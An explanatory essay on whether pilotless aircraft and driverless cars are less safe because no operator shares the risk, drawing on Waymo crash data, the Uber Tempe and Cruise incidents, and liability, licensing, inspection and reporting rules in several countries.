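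EHang's ticket sales don't contradict the surveys. If 17% of people in a city of 10 million were willing to fly without a pilot, as in the UBS survey, there would be 1.7 million potential customers. A company making 50 two-passenger flights a day would need more than 46 years to carry them all. An airline couldn't rely only on willing passengers. If it removed the pilots from a full flight of 180 passengers and 54% of them stayed at home, matching the share who told UBS they were unlikely to fly without a pilot, it would lose 97 passengers.

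A sightseeing flight also attracts people who want to try something new, while most airline passengers just want to get somewhere. A company could test whether people act on what they tell researchers by offering the same trip at the same price with and without a pilot. It could then lower the price of the pilotless trip until passengers switched.

Many people already ride driverless metros, which suggests that passengers can get used to operators who don't share their risk. But a train can usually stop safely when something goes wrong, while an aircraft has to land first, so passengers may reasonably want more from whoever is flying it.

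### Why the answers still matter

Public reluctance is weak evidence about whether pilotless aircraft are safe. Passengers have no accident record to judge them by, and fewer than 10% of people in the Ansys survey knew how much airliners already rely on autopilot. When Ansys told people that a pilot had controlled only the first and last ten minutes of their most recent flight, 36% said they would feel safer on an autonomous plane. Some objections aren't about safety. When the Kingston researchers asked passengers about wider concerns, 24% chose job losses.

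But companies can't make money from aircraft that people won't board. Nusca reports UBS's estimate that pilotless planes could save airlines $35 billion a year, including $31 billion from employing fewer highly skilled staff. These potential savings are a strong incentive to remove pilots, but also a reason to spend money on winning passengers over first.

A proven safety record was the factor that passengers in the Kingston study most often said would influence them. Both they and the pilots supported starting with cargo flights or smaller crews. Showing that pilotless aircraft are as safe as airliners could take a very long time. Suppose airliners have one fatal crash in every 10 million flights. A pilotless cargo fleet would need about 30 million flights without a crash of that severity to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. At 1,000 flights a day, that would take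 82 years. Cargo aircraft with no one aboard, like military drones, might also be a poor guide to how safely operators would fly passengers.

Keeping someone on the aircraft would be a quicker way to reassure passengers. A uniformed attendant who couldn't fly would share the passengers' danger and might comfort them, but couldn't land the aircraft if the remote pilot lost contact. A trained backup pilot could, but would cost more. Passengers might find the two equally reassuring, so regulators would have to decide whether the person on board needs to be able to fly.

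## Are driverless cars less safe because no driver is at risk?

Robotaxis already carry passengers without a human driver in several American cities, so we can count how often they crash. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published by far the most data. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 180 instead of about 1,020.

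| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone hurt | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Someone seriously hurt or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's driverless cars have crashed less often than cars driven by people. If safe driving depended on the driver's fear of injury, they should have crashed more often. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

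Waymo has an interest in these figures, but outside researchers got a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American nonprofit, studied about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The second figure varied a lot between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study relied on Waymo's own mileage data and on crash reports that the companies had filed, so it wasn't completely independent.

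### How Waymo built the comparison

Waymo calculated crash rates for human drivers from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its robotaxis use, and left out freeways. Crash rates also differ within a county, so Waymo gave more weight to human driving in the areas where its own cars drive most. Without that step, robotaxis that drive mostly in busy city centres would look less safe than they are.

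A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone was allegedly hurt, inside or outside the robotaxi, no matter whose fault it was. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. So if a robotaxi braked strangely and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash wouldn't appear in Waymo's total.

Waymo also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This is reasonable, but the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and still shows an 82% reduction.

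The airbag figures suggest that Waymo's lower injury rate isn't mainly due to its robotaxis sometimes driving around empty. Empty trips make injuries less likely even if the cars crash just as often, but airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but that isn't the main explanation either. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

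The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't work out a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Even if sober, attentive driving would eliminate half of all human injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than the remaining human rate. The drunk drivers were also risking their own lives, so sharing the risk does not always deter people from driving dangerously.

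### Crashes that could kill a driver

A driver's fear for herself should prevent some crashes more than others. She could easily die if she hits a tree or if another car hits her side-on at an intersection, but she is unlikely to get hurt if she hits a pedestrian. If taking away that fear were costly, robotaxis should do relatively badly in the crashes that endanger people in the car. These are Waymo's figures for injury crashes:

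| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |

The robotaxis did best in the two kinds of crash that a human driver has most reason to fear. Software doesn't get drunk or fall asleep, and that alone could explain the pattern, so the result doesn't show that fear is useless to human drivers.

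The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are also encouraging, because Waymo's software seems to protect them considerably better than the average driver does. A driver's self-preservation never protected them much, so they depended more on the driver's skill, conscience and fear of the law.

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and other drivers probably cause many of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that automated cars in the IIHS study rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

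### Into the construction zone

None of these figures cover freeways, where Waymo has had its most publicized failures. In May 2026, a Waymo carrying passengers drove onto a closed freeway in the Bay Area. One passenger, Elliot Slade, wrote that it "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from the police, according to SFist (2026). He said he felt "utterly helpless". Slade shared the danger, but this didn't affect how the car drove because he wasn't driving it.

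Waymo stopped its freeway rides. It then recalled about 4,000 cars over 13 incidents at closed construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area, Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports. The cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, and more incidents followed. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then suspended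 freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only in California. Waymo said nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the cars didn't hit anything.

Waymo then issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one because cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and notes that Waymo's filing offered no final fix.

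A driverless car can be much safer than human drivers on ordinary streets and still fail in a situation most people handle easily. A human driver would probably have stopped at the cones, but mainly because people know what cones mean.

### Careless company or confused software?

Software lacks the fear of death that makes human drivers careful, but it also lacks the hurry to get home that can lead them to take risks. If weak incentives contributed to these failures, they were the incentives of the people who decided that the software was ready.

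There are good reasons to blame the software's limits. Three cars entered the same closure on the same day, as we would expect if they all ran a program with the same flaw. Waymo also had plenty to lose from a repeat of May's incidents, since regulators and journalists were watching. The repeat led to the loss of freeway service in all five areas that had it. Waymo probably thought it had fixed the problem.

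But someone at Waymo decided to put the cars back on freeways, and the fix didn't work. The DMV noted that cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the steps Waymo took after May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waiting would have cost Waymo money, because trips that avoid freeways can take much longer. Perhaps its managers would have waited if they had been in every car. But sharing the risk may not have been enough, since OceanGate's chief executive kept diving in his own submersible.

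Waymo's internal records could help settle the question. Suppose its engineers tested the software on 1,000 simulated closures before freeway rides resumed. If the software handled all of them and then failed on Route 101, the tests had missed something, and the failure is weak evidence about incentives. If it failed 50 of them and managers approved it anyway, they knowingly accepted the risk. It would also help to know whether any staff objected and whether there was pressure to meet a relaunch deadline.

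Investigators could also check the cars' logs to see whether each car recognized the closure. If it didn't, the problem was technical, but a car that recognized the closure and drove on might have been following a deliberate design choice, such as making the software less hesitant because passengers disliked delays. Investigators could also compare how quickly Waymo fixes faults that mainly endanger road workers with how quickly it fixes faults that endanger its customers.

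### Advising a car or steering it

Robotaxis without a driver still get help from people. In remote assistance, which Waymo uses, the software does the driving. When a situation is unclear, it sends a person a question, such as whether the car can go around an obstacle. In remote driving, a person outside the car steers and brakes using video.

Delay is much more dangerous when driving a car remotely than when advising a stopped car, where it mostly lengthens the trip. A car going 30 mph travels more than three metres in a quarter of a second, so a remote driver who brakes for a child may brake too late.

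The lack of personal danger could matter more for a remote driver than for a remote assistant, because the driver constantly chooses how fast to go and how much room to leave. An assistant makes fewer decisions, but some of them are important. If an assistant carelessly confirms that a closed lane is open, the car may drive towards people working in it.

In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants, some of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. If each car sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, an assistant would be busy for about 21 minutes of every hour. But if all 43 cars sent requests at once, the last would wait about 21 minutes. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights and robotaxis stopped in the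 street while their requests piled up.

Waymo cites an outside audit which found that its remote assistance follows the industry's best practices. Its safety page doesn't include response times or error rates for the remote assistants. Error rates would be especially useful, because researchers could show the same scenes to people sitting in the cars and see whether they answered more carefully than the remote assistants.

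In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, recommended banning people from remotely driving a car they can't see directly, with nobody on board to take over, unless the company has special permission. Its concerns included unreliable connections, hacking and how much a driver can notice on a screen, which would be problems however much the driver had to lose.

### The safety driver in Tempe

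A person behind the wheel of a self-driving car may not be watching the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to correct its mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

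The safety driver more likely looked away because she had come to trust the car than because she had little to fear. IIHS warns that many drivers trust partly automated cars too much, and that supervising them is monotonous, which wears down drivers' attention. The safety driver wasn't hurt, and drivers seldom are when a car hits a pedestrian, but she couldn't have known in advance that the danger would be a pedestrian. If the software had missed a truck, the same inattention could have killed her.

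She also risked prison. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She hadn't kept her eyes on the road despite the risk of prosecution, perhaps because a crash seemed so unlikely.

Uber could have done more than the safety driver to make the test safe. It had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its managers could watch video of safety drivers at work, but the NTSB found that they rarely did. Regular checks could have caught a driver using her phone long before anyone died.

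### What about other companies?

Waymo's record on city streets shows that a car can be safe without a driver who shares the danger. But it doesn't rule out that some safety is lost when nobody at the controls can get hurt, because good software could more than make up for the loss.

The obvious test is to compare the crash rates of Waymo's cars with and without a safety driver. IIHS counted 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes, 25 of them with a person supervising, but it gives no mileage for the supervised cars, so we can't calculate their crash rate. Even with the mileage, the comparison would be difficult because companies often use safety drivers to test new software, and a safety driver can also prevent crashes simply by braking.

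Other companies may not do as well as Waymo. Alphabet can afford to pay for the harm Waymo causes, so it isn't judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. Waymo also wants to expand, and a bad crash could turn regulators in many cities against it. But a start-up running out of cash might launch too early.

We also know much less about the safety of companies other than Waymo. American regulators make companies report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, but it couldn't tell whether those numbers were high or low for the distance driven. A company with a bad record has little reason to publish its mileage, so the public figures may come mostly from the safest companies. IIHS's president said the current system isn't good enough to track a large expansion.

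A rich owner isn't enough to make a robotaxi company safe. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators and later admitted that the report was false. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise had a lot to lose from a bad crash, which also gave it a reason to hide what had happened.

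## What can take the place of personal danger?

A crash can hurt a pilot on board whether or not anyone investigates, sues or prosecutes. Every substitute for that danger depends on other people, who may act late or not at all. We can compare the substitutes by asking whether each one affects whoever makes the safety decision, whether it is large enough to change that decision, whether anyone is likely to apply it, and whether the person it affects can prevent the accident.

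Personal danger itself doesn't pass all four tests. It is large and needs nobody to enforce it, but it never reached the manager who sets the maintenance budget, and it achieves nothing when the pilot has no way to avoid the crash. These are rough answers for an air taxi with a remote pilot:

| Substitute | Reaches the person deciding? | Large enough? | Likely to be applied? | Can that person prevent the accident? |
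|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | The pilot, seldom managers | Yes | Rarely | Not always |
| Loss of licence | The pilot | Yes, for a career pilot | Sometimes, even without a crash | Not always |
| Company liability and insurance | Owners and managers | If the company can pay | If victims can prove the cause | Yes, through design, staffing and maintenance |
| Approval and inspection | Managers | Yes, since no approval means no income | Approval yes, inspection varies | Yes, for hazards someone thought to test |
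| Records and investigation | Pilot and managers | Only with consequences attached | If someone looks at the records | Mostly the next accident |
| Authority to refuse a trip | The pilot | If refusing costs the pilot little | Depends on the employer | Yes, before departure |
| Reporting without blame | Anyone who sees a problem | If reporting costs them little | Depends on trust | Only if someone acts on the report |

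### Punishing the operator

Prison frightens rich and poor operators alike, but prosecutors usually act only after someone gets hurt, and carelessness rarely hurts anyone. Suppose a pilot would pay $10 to avoid the effort of the pre-flight check, which prevents one fatal crash in 100,000 flights. Suppose she would also pay $1 million to stay out of prison, and prosecutors convicted half of the pilots whose skipped checks killed someone. The threat of prison would then make the check worth only $5 to her, so she would still skip it if she cared only about herself.

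Punishment works better when people expect to get caught. In 2012, the Community Preventive Services Task Force, an American expert panel, reviewed studies of publicized police checkpoints for drunk drivers. In the typical study, deaths in alcohol-related crashes fell by about 9%. Drunk drivers already risk their own lives, so the checkpoints deterred some people whom personal danger had not.

Regulators can take away a licence before a crash happens, so losing one is a more likely punishment than prison. But this threat only works on people who need a licence. The FAA currently holds a drone's remote pilot responsible for operating it safely, according to its *Section 8. Other Information and Best Practices*. Under its draft rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, the people supervising flights wouldn't need a pilot's certificate, so the FAA would have none to take away. A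 flight coordinator, who watches the flights, would need only five hours of recent experience with the type of aircraft, according to DroneXL.

Germany has kept the operator's position much closer to that of an ordinary driver. Since 1 December 2025, people there have been able to drive cars on public roads from a control room (heise online's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars*). A remote driver, like a driver in the car, must compensate accident victims unless he or she can disprove fault. This preserves the legal part of the driver's personal stake. Such liability is fair only if the video and controls are good enough for a careful driver to avoid the accident.

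### The moral crumple zone

The idea that the person nearest to a failed system takes the blame comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. She compared that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The human in an automated system instead protects the reputations of the technology and its makers.

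One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed operators only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly from automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

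The fatal Uber crash in Tempe fits the idea fairly well. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, which had cut the crew of each car and rarely checked what safety drivers were doing. The fit is imperfect because the driver could have braked if she had been watching the road, although people are bad at the kind of monitoring Uber had assigned her.

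Blaming someone who couldn't have prevented an accident is unfair and does little for safety. The next operator can't do better with the same equipment, and the company has less reason to change it.

The usual reply is that lawmakers can avoid this by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. Britain has tried to do this for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every approved vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is legally responsible for how it drives. A "user-in-charge", someone in the car who could take control but isn't driving while an approved self-driving feature is on, can't commit an offence through the way the car drives itself.

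The car can end this immunity by signalling the user to take over within a set time. It must warn the user before the time runs out, and a user who then fails to take over becomes responsible for the consequences. But the user is still protected if the car's response breaches its approval requirements. Users remain responsible for things they can easily control, such as paying tolls and parking legally before they walk away.

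This division is sensible, but users could still be blamed unfairly. A user who claims immunity in court must prove that the feature was on and that the time to take over hadn't run out. The evidence will probably be in the car's data, which the company may hold. Ten seconds might also be enough for an alert user but too short for someone who has been reading for an hour, since the law lets users stop watching the road. Companies and newspapers can also still blame the nearest person, whatever the statute says.

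The American drone proposal divides control differently. A flight coordinator could tell an aircraft to change its speed, altitude or heading but couldn't fly it with a joystick. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry groups objected that this effectively rules out traditional pilot control. A coordinator with so little control shouldn't get much of the blame for a crash, but will also have fewer ways to prevent one. If the manufacturer's approved instructions don't call for a coordinator, nobody would have to watch the flight.

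The draft also makes one person, the operations supervisor, "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the safety of all the company's drones. That could help if the supervisor can ground the fleet or hire more staff. Otherwise, the supervisor may become a new crumple zone, blamed for accidents they had little power to prevent.

### Who pays, and who has to stop?

The British, German and American rules and the EU's Product Liability Directive put pressure on different people:

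| Law | Who pays victims | Who can be prosecuted | Who can be stopped from operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Insurers, and companies under redress orders | Companies and certain managers, mainly over safety information | The authorised company or licensed operator |
| Germany's remote driving ordinance | The system's operator, even without fault, and a driver at fault | The remote driver, under ordinary law | The system's operator, and a driver who loses a licence |
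| Proposed US drone rule | Left to other laws | Left mostly to other laws | The company, through its permit or certificate |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer and some other businesses, regardless of fault | Nobody | Nobody |

Under a 2018 British law, insurers compensate victims of self-driving car accidents and can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident. The government can also order a self-driving company to compensate road users, and can fine it if it breaks requirements or its car commits a traffic infraction. The government can set the maximum fine in proportion to the company's turnover, so that a large company can't treat it as a small running cost.

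A company that truthfully reports its car's faults and then causes a crash mostly faces these civil penalties, although general laws such as the one on corporate manslaughter still apply. The Act's main criminal offences for companies concern false or withheld safety information, the sort of concealment that Cruise admitted to in the United States. The penalties are heavier if the information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of accident and someone then dies or is seriously injured in an accident of that kind.

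Each company must also nominate someone to answer for the information it gives the government. If the company commits one of these offences, so does that person, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are also guilty if they consented to or connived in the offence. The law thus gives a personal stake to people who never shared the physical danger. But the nominated person could become another crumple zone if engineers hide test results from them. This is presumably why the law allows the defence and requires the person to consent to being nominated.

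Most of the British scheme isn't running yet. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* says full implementation, including the approval of self-driving vehicles, is expected in the second half of 2027.

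The German ordinance makes the operator of the whole remote driving system the vehicle's legal keeper. CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* explains that the operator is therefore liable for accidents even when it did nothing wrong. Authorities can also attach conditions to a permit, such as a speed limit, a ban on driving in bad weather or an extra safety supervisor in the control room. These rules put pressure on both the company and the driver, which seems wise because the company chooses the equipment and the driver decides when to brake.

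In the United States, the FAA described its drone proposal as shifting responsibilities "from individuals to organizations". DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) says that companies would have to make sure their staff are qualified and fit for duty. The proposal would also limit working time to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. The White House has been reviewing the final version, which could differ from the draft, since July 2026.

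One provision would shift part of the burden of avoiding collisions onto people who share the danger. In some airspace, pilots of crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. These pilots could die in a collision, so they have a strong reason to avoid one, but they may not see a small drone in time. The drone's supervisor would be safe on the ground. Ryan reports that after further comments on the idea in 2026, the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing such collisions.

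The EU directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, and it now explicitly covers AI and other software, as well as psychological harm (Covington, 2025). It doesn't cover a remote pilot's carelessness unless a defect also contributed. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, so a robotaxi sold earlier generally stays under the old rules. EU countries must also write the directive into their own laws. As of September 2026, three had finished and twelve had draft legislation (Baird, 2026). Victims in countries that haven't finished may have to wait for the full benefit, because a directive can't by itself impose obligations on a private company.

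### What companies notice

A company with a large fleet should respond to the cost of accidents more consistently than one pilot does, because it operates far more flights. A pilot who skips the $10 check on 5,000 flights will probably never have a crash as a result. A company that skips it on 300,000 flights a year should expect about three extra crashes each year, and has a 95% chance of at least one. If each crash killed ten passengers and cost the company $10 million per death, the company would save $3 million a year on checks and lose $300 million on crashes. Its insurer would also notice and could raise the premium.

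Rarer disasters are easier to ignore. Suppose a fault in the same fleet causes one such crash every 10 million flights, and a fix costs $2 million a year. The chance of a crash in any year is about 3%, so the expected harm is $3 million a year and the fix is worthwhile. But a company with only $50 million to lose would expect to pay $1.5 million a year, less than the fix costs, and limited liability usually protects its shareholders' other wealth. A richer company would also expect to pay $1.5 million a year if victims could prove the cause only half the time. And a manager who planned to leave after three years would have a 91% chance of leaving before the first crash.

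Lawmakers can correct some of this. Britain requires self-driving companies to be in good financial standing. Under the EU directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Even a rich manufacturer can misjudge the risk of a disaster. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second MAX crashed less than five months after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted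 him.

The airline pilots who died had a very strong reason to prevent those crashes. But Boeing had left the software out of their manuals, so they didn't know it existed before the first crash.

### Does liability reduce accidents?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from cars and aircraft with people at the controls. In a 2004 study of American states from 1970 to 1998, Cohen and Dehejia found more traffic deaths where no-fault insurance laws restricted lawsuits between drivers. This suggests the threat of being sued makes people drive more carefully. But a 2010 study by RAND, a research organization, found little sign that no-fault insurance raised accident rates.

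In 1994, Congress ended most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that aircraft became less likely to crash once they passed that age, and also found direct evidence that their owners and pilots took more care. Apparently the possibility of compensation had made some people less careful even though their own lives were at risk.

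Manufacturers may still respond to liability, but they can't do much about the design of an aircraft they sold 18 years ago, so the study is better evidence about owners than about designers. It does suggest that making manufacturers pay for accidents could make others who can prevent them less careful. An air-taxi operator might inspect its aircraft less often if it expected the software company to pay for crashes.

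Financial pressure also seems to affect how careful companies are. The economist Nancy Rose (1990) studied large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. An airline in financial trouble may cut maintenance or hire less experienced pilots, although poor management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

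There seems to be no comparable evidence on whether liability changes accident rates among remote operators or robotaxi companies. The German ordinance is only a year old, and the new British and EU rules have barely begun to apply. A good test would compare similar fleets under different liability rules, but there are still few fleets to compare.

### Checking before anyone gets hurt

Approval doesn't depend on a victim winning in court, and it affects even a company with nothing left to lose. Britain will approve a self-driving car only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching it. The government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) consultation proposes that the car should drive as well as a "careful and competent" human, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought this standard too low, while companies objected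 that nobody could measure a higher one.

Officials plan to judge this by how the car behaves, for example whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to road conditions. Such tests will catch only the failures that someone thinks to test for, and Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway closures even after years of driving. The government will therefore also be able to suspend an approval while it investigates a suspected problem, without the usual notice to the company if the matter is urgent.

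The FAA has proposed letting drones fly without traditional airworthiness certificates if manufacturers test them against standards developed by the industry, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Larger or riskier operations would face a thorough review. This process would cost less than traditional certification, but it would rely more on companies to look for their own faults.

There is good evidence that inspections can prevent injuries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. These workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than similar workplaces that weren't inspected, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the agency chose at random, the difference is unlikely to be due to safer companies getting more inspections. However, an inspector can spot a missing guard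 on a machine much more easily than a flaw in driving software.

### Records that someone reads

Recorded data can make punishment more likely and reveal a problem before it kills someone. Wouters and Bos (2000) estimated that accidents fell by about 20% when employers installed data recorders in Dutch and Belgian vehicle fleets and used them to give drivers feedback. Those drivers already had their own safety at stake, so monitoring may also make remote operators more careful.

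Under the American proposal, companies would record each flight's path, staff, mechanical problems and maintenance, and manufacturers would record their test data. But somebody has to look at the records, and Uber's managers rarely looked at the video of their safety drivers.

A company is also a poor judge of its own accidents. Britain plans to have independent investigators for self-driving vehicles. The government can also require companies to hand over information, and get a warrant to search their premises if they refuse. If someone is required to make a statement, prosecutors usually can't use it as evidence against that person unless it was false. People can therefore explain mistakes more freely, and regulators can still use their answers to decide whether to suspend the cars.

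### Making it cheap to refuse

Most of these substitutes increase what people lose by being careless. An employer could instead reduce what they lose by being cautious. In the earlier example, a remote pilot accepts a $50 bonus to fly in poor weather because she expects to lose only $1 by going. If the company pays the $50 whether she flies or cancels, that expected $1 loss is enough reason to cancel, and so is a small amount of conscience. The company would then need to discourage needless cancellations, perhaps by having another pilot review them afterwards.

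Formal authority matters less if people can be fired for using it, as OceanGate's director of marine operations was. Since 2000, American law has protected airline workers from retaliation when they report safety violations. Remote operators need similar protection, and perhaps more, because fear for their own lives no longer helps them stand up to a manager.

The authority also has to cover the decision that creates the risk. A remote pilot who can cancel a flight but can't refuse a sixth aircraft on her screen has no protection against overload. Her authority also helps only if she recognizes the danger, which may be harder when she can't hear the aircraft or feel it move.

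### Punishing mistakes or hearing about them

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They reported the incident to United, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

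The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, and in 1976 handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which couldn't punish anyone. Pilots have a selfish reason to report honestly, because those who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension if the violation wasn't a crime and didn't cause an accident.

The threat of punishment can strongly affect how often air traffic controllers report mistakes. In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, wrote that the company received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Dutch prosecutors decided to charge the controllers involved in a 1998 incident at Amsterdam, where an airliner had to abandon its take-off because another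 aircraft was crossing the runway. According to Ruitenberg, a Dutch controller, incident reports then fell by about half.

Naviair could hardly have fixed problems that its controllers were afraid to mention, though more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Some of the 980 may have been trivial, and neither case shows what happened to the accident rate.

Aviation regulators have mostly settled on a compromise called "just culture", which protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are reckless or break rules deliberately. Telling them apart is difficult. A remote pilot might miss a warning because she is watching six aircraft, which is an honest mistake, or because she is watching a film, which isn't. An operator who doesn't trust the employer or the prosecutor to see the difference may not report either.

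Punishing companies instead of individuals makes it easier for staff to speak up, but it can tempt the company to hide problems. The American drone proposal would require companies to report lost connections, unplanned landings and property damage above $500 to the FAA, which also decides whether they can keep flying. A confidential channel to someone with no power to punish, like the one NASA runs for pilots, would let a flight coordinator report what the company leaves out.
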